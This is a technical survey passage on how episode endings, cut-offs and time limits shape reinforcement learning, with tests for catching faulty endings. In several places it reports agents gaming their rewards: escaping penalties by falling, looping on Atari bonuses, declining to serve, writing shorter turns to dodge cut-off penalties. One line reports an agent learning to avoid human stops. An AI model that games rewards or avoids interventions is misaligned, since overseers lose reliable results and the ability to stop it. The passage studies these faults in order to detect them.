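The most detailed evidence on cut-offs in long agent runs comes from Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to repair defects in scientific simulation code. One set of tasks used LAPS, a plasma simulator, and the other used an ocean model. After each run, a program rebuilt the code, ran the simulation and scored the result from 0 to 1. The agent had at most 50 turns and 65,536 tokens.

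A run can end because the agent has finished or because it has run out of turns or tokens. Only a run that the agent finished shows whether the repair worked. If a cut-off run scores 0 in a group with a positive average, its advantage is negative, and training makes all its tokens less likely. If every run in the group scores 0, the group produces no update. The longest runs often attempt the hardest repairs, and when every token has equal weight, they also receive the largest penalty. The model can therefore do better on its objective by solving the task or by writing less.

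The researchers' remedy is the third row of the earlier table. A run that exhausts its budget counts in the group's average, but a mask removes its tokens from the update. They compared one training run with the mask and one without it:

| | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.339, rising to 0.573, then falling to 0.078 | 0.487 to 0.914 |
| Tokens per turn | 1125 to 327 | 1095 to 1165 |
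| Turns per run | 34.9 to 49.5 | 32.2 to 24.1 |
| Runs cut off | 29% to 39% | 28.9% to 2.3% |

Without the mask, the model learned to write shorter turns, which accomplished less, so the agent needed more of them. The average run came close to the limit of 50 turns, and the share of runs cut off rose to 39%. The penalty for being cut off thus caused more cut-offs, which brought more penalties. Total run length still fell from roughly 39,000 tokens to 16,000, estimated by multiplying average turns per run by average tokens per turn. With the mask, runs also became shorter, but the agent did this by finishing in fewer turns of about the same length.

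The mechanism fits these numbers well, but they come from a single pair of runs. Geng and colleagues did not estimate how much results vary between random seeds, and the two runs already differed in reward at their first recorded step. They checked one other explanation, that the data had become a poor match for the changing policy, and found no sign that the match worsened much during the collapse.

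The masked policies also improved on tasks kept out of training. After 30 training steps, the average reward rose from 0.357 to 0.857 on 14 plasma tasks and from 0.286 to 0.571 on 21 ocean tasks. These gains are relative to the untrained model, so they show that training worked with the mask, but not how much the mask contributed. The agents also received hints giving the file, line and type of defect.

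They switched off DAPO's gradual length penalty for a similar reason. In an audit of one run, 119 of the 142 penalized cases had already failed, so the penalty added little information beyond the score. It also penalized some cases that had finished with a perfect score.

Geng and colleagues mask runs that use up their turns or tokens, but not runs that hit infrastructure timeouts, so by their formula the tokens of a timed-out run stay in the update. If such a run scored 0, the update would train the model away from whatever it had been doing when the server was slow, unless the code discards the run at another point. Keeping the run in the group average would also be wrong, since a machine failure is not evidence of how hard the task is. The researchers leave infrastructure errors out of the results when they evaluate finished models, and it would be sensible to do the same in training.

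*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses the same mask to train agents that search for information, but only when a limit is the sole reason a run has no valid answer. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also masks runs that stop without giving any answer. The stated aim is to keep the penalty from discouraging long exploration. But this rule penalizes an agent less for stopping early without an answer than for answering wrongly, even when no limit forced it to stop.

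The choice of framework doesn't determine how training scores cut-off answers. DAPO and ScienceIDE both build on verl, an open framework for training language models with reinforcement learning, but Yu and colleagues started with a punitive score for these answers, while Geng and colleagues started without one.

### Ending runs that have lost track of the problem

An agent that misremembers what it has learned may ask the same question repeatedly until it reaches the turn limit, wasting most of the run. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called T³ that ends such runs early during training.

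Ending runs early has been tested on puzzles in which the model has to gather information over several turns. In GuessNumbers, the model guesses a hidden number and learns how many digits are right, and the run ends as soon as a guess contradicts an earlier clue. In CircuitDecoding, the model tests hidden logic circuits to work out which candidates they match, and the run ends after three turns in a row that rule out no candidates.

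Their argument is about credit. Suppose a critic gives a run a 0.3 chance of success at the start. Five good questions raise this to 0.6, ten useless ones lower it to 0.2, and the run fails. With γ and λ both equal to 1, the advantage of the first question is the sum of all later surprises:

+0.3 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.3

Training therefore makes the first question less likely, even though it was a good question. If the run ends after the fifth question and the algorithm bootstraps from the critic's value estimate of 0.6, the advantage is +0.3.

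The advantage here also depends on whether the code labels the early end a termination or a truncation. If the code treats it as a termination with a score of 0, the advantage is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, as before. The paper's proof covers the bootstrapped version. With λ below 1, cutting the run changes the early advantages under either label, because distant TD errors get less weight.

Training gains were large on some tasks and negligible on others. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 61.7% to 77.8% on CircuitDecoding with PPO and from 61.3% to 91.4% on GuessNumbers with GRPO. On a puzzle that asks the model to explain a strange situation, one of the scores fell slightly with the GSPO algorithm.

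Cutting runs at random separates the effect of shorter runs from that of a well-chosen stopping point. In CircuitDecoding, Zou and colleagues ended the run after each step with a fixed probability:

| Rule for ending a run early | Success on CircuitDecoding |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| At random, 10% per step | 69.0% |
| At random, 20% per step | 57.5% |
| At random, 50% per step | 13.2% |
| Three steps without progress | 77.8% |
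| Four steps without progress | 79.3% |

Mild random cutting gave nearly half the gain of the three-step rule, so part of the benefit probably comes from shorter runs alone. Heavier cutting cut off the runs the model needed to learn from. A run that takes five steps to succeed has a 59% chance of finishing when the chance of being cut is 10% at each step, but only a 3% chance when it is 50%. In a task where the model infers a person's taste in films, random cutting added at most 2.7 points, compared with 7 for the progress rule.

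In a separate test of the harm from ending good runs, the researchers took successful runs from a trained model, which could last up to ten turns, and cut some of them at the third turn with a set probability. The more runs they cut, the lower the advantages of the early tokens became. They did no further training, so the test measures the distortion in the training signal, not its effect on what the model learns.

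The rules also give the model information about the task, as a hand-written fall condition does for a walking robot. Ending a GuessNumbers run at the first contradictory guess marks the step where the logic failed. In the film task, the rule compares the model's estimate with the true answer. Zou and colleagues also tried ending the run when the estimate stops changing, which doesn't require the true answer. This version scored 44.3%, 50.7% and 49.0% at three thresholds, compared with 42.0% without early endings and 49.0% with the original rule. Access to the answer therefore doesn't explain the gain in this task, though its size varies with the threshold.

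### Stopping early under a known budget

Training that penalizes cut-offs might lead released models to rush or abandon work when they know they have a budget. In ScienceIDE's unmasked run, such a penalty coincided with much shorter turns, but the evidence that training makes released models rush is much weaker.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives agents a token budget to turn their abilities into a cheap, reusable tool. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent declared the task complete before the budget ran out, but many of the results were poor. On one task, two agents' solutions scored 0.194 and 0.113, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 0.444 when it did the task directly. Removing the cut-off helped some agents substantially, but most runs still fell short of the underlying model. The budget therefore explains some of the failures, but an agent that stops early with a poor solution may have misjudged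 its work.

The evaluation in ScienceIDE shows the same ambiguity. Agents had an hour for each task. Anthropic's Haiku never ran out of time. Its failed attempts lasted 7.7 minutes on average, and about three quarters of all its attempts left the code no better than the defective version they started from. A Qwen model used the full hour in 37.3% of its attempts. Geng and colleagues caution that the way a run ended can't show why the agent stopped.

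An agent could also stop early because it can't tell how much work remains. *BAGEN* (2026) tests this by telling an agent partway through a task how many tokens each turn has used and asking whether it can finish within the limit. The agent answers with a range for the tokens it still needs or with "impossible".

To test whether training limits cause early stopping, researchers would have to train copies of the same model, treat cut-offs differently for each copy, and then give every copy the same tasks with and without a stated budget. If the copies penalized for cut-offs stopped sooner only when the budget was stated, they would have learned to respond to the limit. If they stopped sooner in both conditions, they would have learned to write less however much the task allows.

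## Testing an environment's endings before trusting a result

The reward curve can rise even when a walker is learning to fall or a robot arm is learning to hover beside its target. A few tests expose these faults, and the easiest requires only better logging.

### Log why each episode ended

The training code should record the cause of every ending (goal, each kind of failure, time limit, human stop, software error) and plot each cause's share of episodes over training, next to the average episode length. Gymnasium's two flags are too coarse for this because a fall and a reached goal both count as terminations.

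| Pattern in the log | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Return rises while episodes get shorter and end in failure | The agent is escaping negative rewards |
| More episodes reach the time limit while successes stall | The agent earns more by continuing than by finishing |
| Almost every episode hits the limit from the start | The limit is too short for the task |
| Human stops and task success fall together | The agent is avoiding stops at the expense of the task |

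The last pattern appeared in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* even when a stop carried no penalty.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a language model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. The reward stayed flat because a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer, so all of them failed the check and the model had nothing to learn from. This had looked like a fault in the algorithm. In the third version, with a limit of 1024 tokens, only about 3% of answers were cut off and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3.

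Masking cut-off runs can hide the same fault. In Geng and colleagues' code, a batch in which every run uses up its budget produces a zero gradient, so the model doesn't change, but training continues without an error message. A log should also distinguish exhausted budgets from server timeouts and grading errors, as their mask does.

### Train on a constant reward

In the next test, the reviewer replaces the original reward with +1 at every step to train one agent and −1 at every step to train another, then scores both on the real task. Neither reward contains any information about the task, so whatever the agents learn comes from how episodes start and end.

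If the +1 agent does well, the original result is weaker evidence for the reward than it seemed. For example, if a random policy scores 50, the +1 agent 1000 and the fully trained agent 4000, the ending alone accounts for about 24% of the improvement over random. On Hopper, an agent trained on a constant positive reward from an untrained classifier reached about a third of expert performance in the same way.

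An agent that receives a reward of −1 at every step learns the quickest way to end the episode. In a task that ends only at the goal, it learns to reach the goal. If it instead learns to fall over, drive off the map or crash the simulator, any real reward that is negative early in training will push an agent towards the same ending.

In an environment where every episode has the same length, neither agent should learn anything. If both develop consistent behavior, the code is probably treating the time limit as a termination.

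### The same test in three states

*DERAIL* applies this idea to the learning algorithm with its three-state tasks, EarlyTerm+ (every reward is +1) and EarlyTerm− (every reward is −1). From the first state, every action leads to the second. From there the agent can go back or end the episode, which otherwise lasts 10 steps. The best policy never leaves in EarlyTerm+ and leaves at the first chance in EarlyTerm−. If episodes start in the first state, the returns are:

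| Behaviour | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at the first chance | 2 | −2 |
| Choose at random | 3.9 | −3.9 |
| Never leave | 10 | −10 |

A reviewer needs results from both tasks, because an algorithm that always prolongs episodes gets a perfect score on EarlyTerm+ without learning anything. An algorithm that scores perfectly on EarlyTerm+ but worse than random on EarlyTerm− has a survival bias. The opposite results indicate a termination bias.

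The researchers trained each algorithm 15 times for 500,000 steps, using expert demonstrations or comparisons between clips, without showing it the reward. Two versions of GAIL, from the imitation library and from Stable Baselines, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third version, from the code of AIRL's first author, did the reverse. All three are described as GAIL, so a paper that reports only "GAIL" should also name the implementation, because it can decide the result.

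Learning a reward from comparisons between clips gave expert scores in some runs and random-level scores in others. Clips of equal length always tied, so the reward network kept its random starting values. The sign of those values determined whether the agent stayed in the episode or left it.

The published scores understate some failures. A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, and the researchers cut off negative scores at −1. By the returns above, an agent that never leaves EarlyTerm− would score about −3.3 before the cutoff, while one that leaves EarlyTerm+ at once would score only −0.3. Passing both tasks also doesn't show that an algorithm can tell a good ending from a bad one, since each task has only one terminal state.

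### Add a constant to the reward

In this test, the reviewer adds a constant c to the reward at every step, trains a second agent, and scores both agents with the original reward. Reasonable starting values for c are plus and minus about the size of a typical step reward.

If behaviour changes, the cause may be the endings or the algorithm, because adding a constant also changes how the agent explores when the critic's estimates start near zero, and makes the critic learn larger numbers. To distinguish these explanations, a third run adds c to every step and, like the absorbing-state repair for the walker, a further cγ/(1 − γ) at each termination, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If behaviour changes with the plain constant but not in the third run, the endings caused the change. If it changes in both, the likelier causes are the algorithm or a cut-off that the code counts as a termination.

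Code that normalises rewards by subtracting their running average adds its own offset to each reward, and that offset changes during training. A reviewer should check for this before blaming the environment.

Running scripted policies before training can predict what an agent will learn. Ghoshana Bista's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* recommends running several, including a random policy, one that does nothing and some that are deliberately bad. For testing endings, the useful scripts are one that ends the episode as fast as possible, one that never ends it and one that does the task clumsily. If the clumsy script gets less reward than the one that ends the episode fast, as it did for the walker with a step penalty, an agent new to the task will probably learn to end the episode quickly.

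### Check the learning target by hand

Bista's textbook also includes a short checker for the learning target,

r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

where d is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. The program picks out the steps with d = 1 and confirms that each target equals the immediate reward to within a millionth. This catches code that adds the value of a future after a fall.

When a single flag marks both terminations and time limits, the checker passes code that wrongly ignores future rewards at a time limit, and it would fail correct code that bootstraps there. It also reports a pass when the batch contains no endings. The checker tests the target function printed beside it, so a reviewer has to substitute the one the training code uses.

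A small batch written by hand covers more cases. In this example, every reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic's value is 100 for the state where each step ended and 60 for the first state after a reset.

| Step | Correct target | Wrong targets and their causes |
|---|---|---|
| Episode continues | 100 | |
| Terminated | 1 | 100: the code bootstrapped past the ending |
| Truncated | 100 | 1: counted as a termination; 60.4: used the state after the reset |
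| Terminated and truncated | 1 | 100: the code checked for truncation first |
| Last step of a data window, episode continues | 100 | 1: counted the window's edge as an ending |
| Last step of a data window, truncated | 100 | 199: added the final value twice |

Truncation on the last step of the rollout window is easy to overlook. *rl-triton* treats such a step as an ordinary truncation. It counts the value of the final state once and blocks the value that would otherwise carry back from the edge of the window.

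Checking how an environment's episodes end takes minutes, and a wrong learning target affects every later result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the difference between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in the field. That ranking goes beyond the evidence, since Pardo and colleagues, whom the survey cites, didn't compare this detail with others.

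### Run the agent past its limit

If a time limit exists only for training, the trained agent should keep working after it. To test this, the reviewer removes the limit, runs the agent for perhaps ten times as long, and compares the reward per step before and after the old cut-off. A sharp drop soon after the cut-off suggests that the agent learned to exploit the limit, like the Hopper that dived at step 300, or never learned to act in states it reaches only later.

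Longer runs also expose rare failures. A robot that falls once in 2000 steps on average completes a 1000-step test about 61% of the time, but a 10,000-step test less than 1% of the time. An agent that observes the remaining time can't be tested this way without changes, because that input has no valid value after the time limit.

When most test episodes reach the cap, the score largely measures the cap.

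### Time caps in Atari scores

Time limits can greatly affect scores in Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets agents play these games, can end an episode after a set number of frames. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a small number of games need this cap to make sure they end. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that most work at the time allowed 30 minutes of play, while an influential set of guidelines allowed 5. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score is about six times as high under the longer cap.

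Several algorithms scored almost the same on Atlantis because they all survived to the time limit. Toromanoff and colleagues think the highest published score, 2,311,815, was almost certainly a mistake, because it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

They scored two agents, Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN, under three caps. The table gives each agent's median score over 58 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record. The number in brackets is how many games the agent scored above the record.

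| Cap | Rainbow | Rainbow-IQN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% (0) | 2.61% (0) |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% (1) | 2.81% (1) |
| None | 2.83% (3) | 3.13% (4) |

Rainbow-IQN scored higher than Rainbow under every cap. But Rainbow with no cap scored slightly higher than Rainbow-IQN with a 30-minute cap, so comparing results from two papers that used different caps could have ranked the agents in the wrong order. Most games had only one training run per agent.

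Toromanoff and colleagues recommend no cap on the length of Atari episodes, or a 100-hour cap in practice. They found that an emulator bug could freeze BattleZone, after which more than 20 hours of random actions neither scored nor ended the game. They therefore end an episode after 5 minutes without any reward. This rule also stops agents that stall on purpose. In Tennis, for example, agents at first lose more points than they win, so they learn not to serve and score zero however long the game lasts.

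The rule doesn't stop an agent that keeps collecting small rewards. In Bank Heist, agents learned to take the same reappearing bonus until time ran out. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, had already warned that such loops can maximise the score while ignoring the game's main goal. Suppose one agent loops for 10 points a minute, and another plays properly for 40 points a minute but dies after 10 minutes:

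| Cap | Looping agent | Proper player |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 | 200 |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 400 |
| 100 hours | 60,000 | 400 |

Removing the time limit makes comparison with human records fairer, since people set those over several hours, but it also increases the points an agent can collect from loops. To keep endless games from dominating the mean, Toromanoff and colleagues limit each game's score to 200% of the human record. This hides differences between scores above that limit. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists scores of 216,770 and 450,810 on Time Pilot both as 200%.

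Despite the proposal to drop the cap, the 2021 review argues for keeping it at 30 minutes because some games can loop forever. Scores are therefore comparable only under the same cap.

Papers also differ in how they end training episodes. Machado and colleagues recommend ending them only when the game is over, not at each lost life, partly because the lives signal is specific to each game. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under these guidelines, its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, a drop nearly as large as the gap between Rainbow and the much older DQN. The guidelines also add random repeats of earlier actions and allow all 18 joystick actions, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from no longer ending episodes at each lost life.

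Machado and colleagues also recommend measuring training in frames instead of episodes. In many games, better agents survive longer, so they get more experience from 1000 episodes than weaker ones do, which can exaggerate the difference between them.

### Robot runs that timed out

Robotics researchers often judge a policy from recordings labelled only as successes or timeouts. Suppose 60 of 100 runs finish within the limit, and 15 of the other 40 would have finished with a little more time. Counting every timeout as a failure gives a success rate of 60% instead of 75%. The 60% figure is right if the task has a real deadline, but too low if someone chose the limit for convenience.

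The same error affects a critic trained on the recordings. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, study robot arms that drop things, pick them up again and may still be working when time runs out. Their critic gives a state a value of −1 at success and 1 if success will never come. A state k steps before success has the value

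1 − 2γᵏ

At γ = 0.993, the value is about −0.51 with 40 steps to go and about 0.01 with 100.

The correction has two stages. The first learns values from the successful runs alone, where the number of steps to success is known. The second trains on all runs with the target

(1 − γ) + γ × min(first-stage value of s, V(s′))

Suppose an arm in a timed-out run is holding a bowl just as another arm did 40 steps before succeeding. Without the correction, the state has a value of −1, which marks it as a hopeless failure. With the correction, the first-stage value of −0.51 replaces the −1, and the target is about −0.50. The better value then carries back to earlier states in the run. A timed-out run that never resembles a successful one keeps the value −1.

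Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm moving a bowl to a plate, a simulated arm fitting a nut onto a peg, and a real arm folding cloth under a person's remote control. Half the recorded runs in each data set succeeded. The first figure in the table is the percentage of moments near the end of successful runs when the critic predicted success within the time it actually took. The second is the percentage of moments in timed-out runs when the critic predicted that success was more than a standard task length away. All figures are averages over five training runs.

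| Task | Both stages | No second stage | Critic trained on summed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 98.0 / 92.4 | 84.0 / 97.7 | 70.1 / 99.9 |
| Nut and peg | 72.8 / 89.1 | 62.8 / 92.2 | 56.3 / 93.4 |
| Cloth | 64.3 / 92.3 | 30.4 / 97.1 | 20.0 / 99.1 |

The correction recognises far more of the successes but is somewhat worse on the timeouts, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute this to hopeless states that look like states from successful runs, and they have no clear boundary for how similar two states must be. The gain was smaller on the nut task, where the policy never recovered after dropping the nut, so there was less to correct.

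Part of the critic's worse score may come from the measure, which penalizes it for predicting that a timed-out run was close to success, even if the run was. A direct test would let the simulated runs continue past their limits of 250 and 200 steps and count how many succeed. The comparison above doesn't include this test, so it shows that the critic became more optimistic in mostly the right places, but not how many timed-out runs would have succeeded with more time.

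### What a paper should state about its endings

Bista's checklist for reporting experiments has twelve questions on topics such as random seeds, baselines and stress tests, but none about how episodes end. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark built on the Sonic games, is a better model because it lists the endings. An episode ends when the player passes a set point in the level, loses a life or reaches 4500 steps, and agents may not reset the game early. But the paper calls all three "done" conditions without specifying whether a learner should count rewards after step 4500 as zero.

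A paper should give:

- every condition that ends an episode, with its threshold, in training and in testing;
- how the learning target treats each one, including any terminal reward and the discount factor;
- whether the agent observes the time left;
- the share of test episodes that ended for each reason, including the cap;
- the score of an agent trained on a constant reward, if episode lengths vary.

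Most of this fits in a few lines for a Walker2d experiment. Episodes terminate when the torso leaves the healthy range, with no added penalty, and the learner treats the value of the future as zero. Episodes truncate at step 1000, and the learner bootstraps from the final observation. The discount factor is 0.99, and the agent doesn't observe the time step. Of 100 test episodes, 92 reached step 1000 and 8 ended in a fall.
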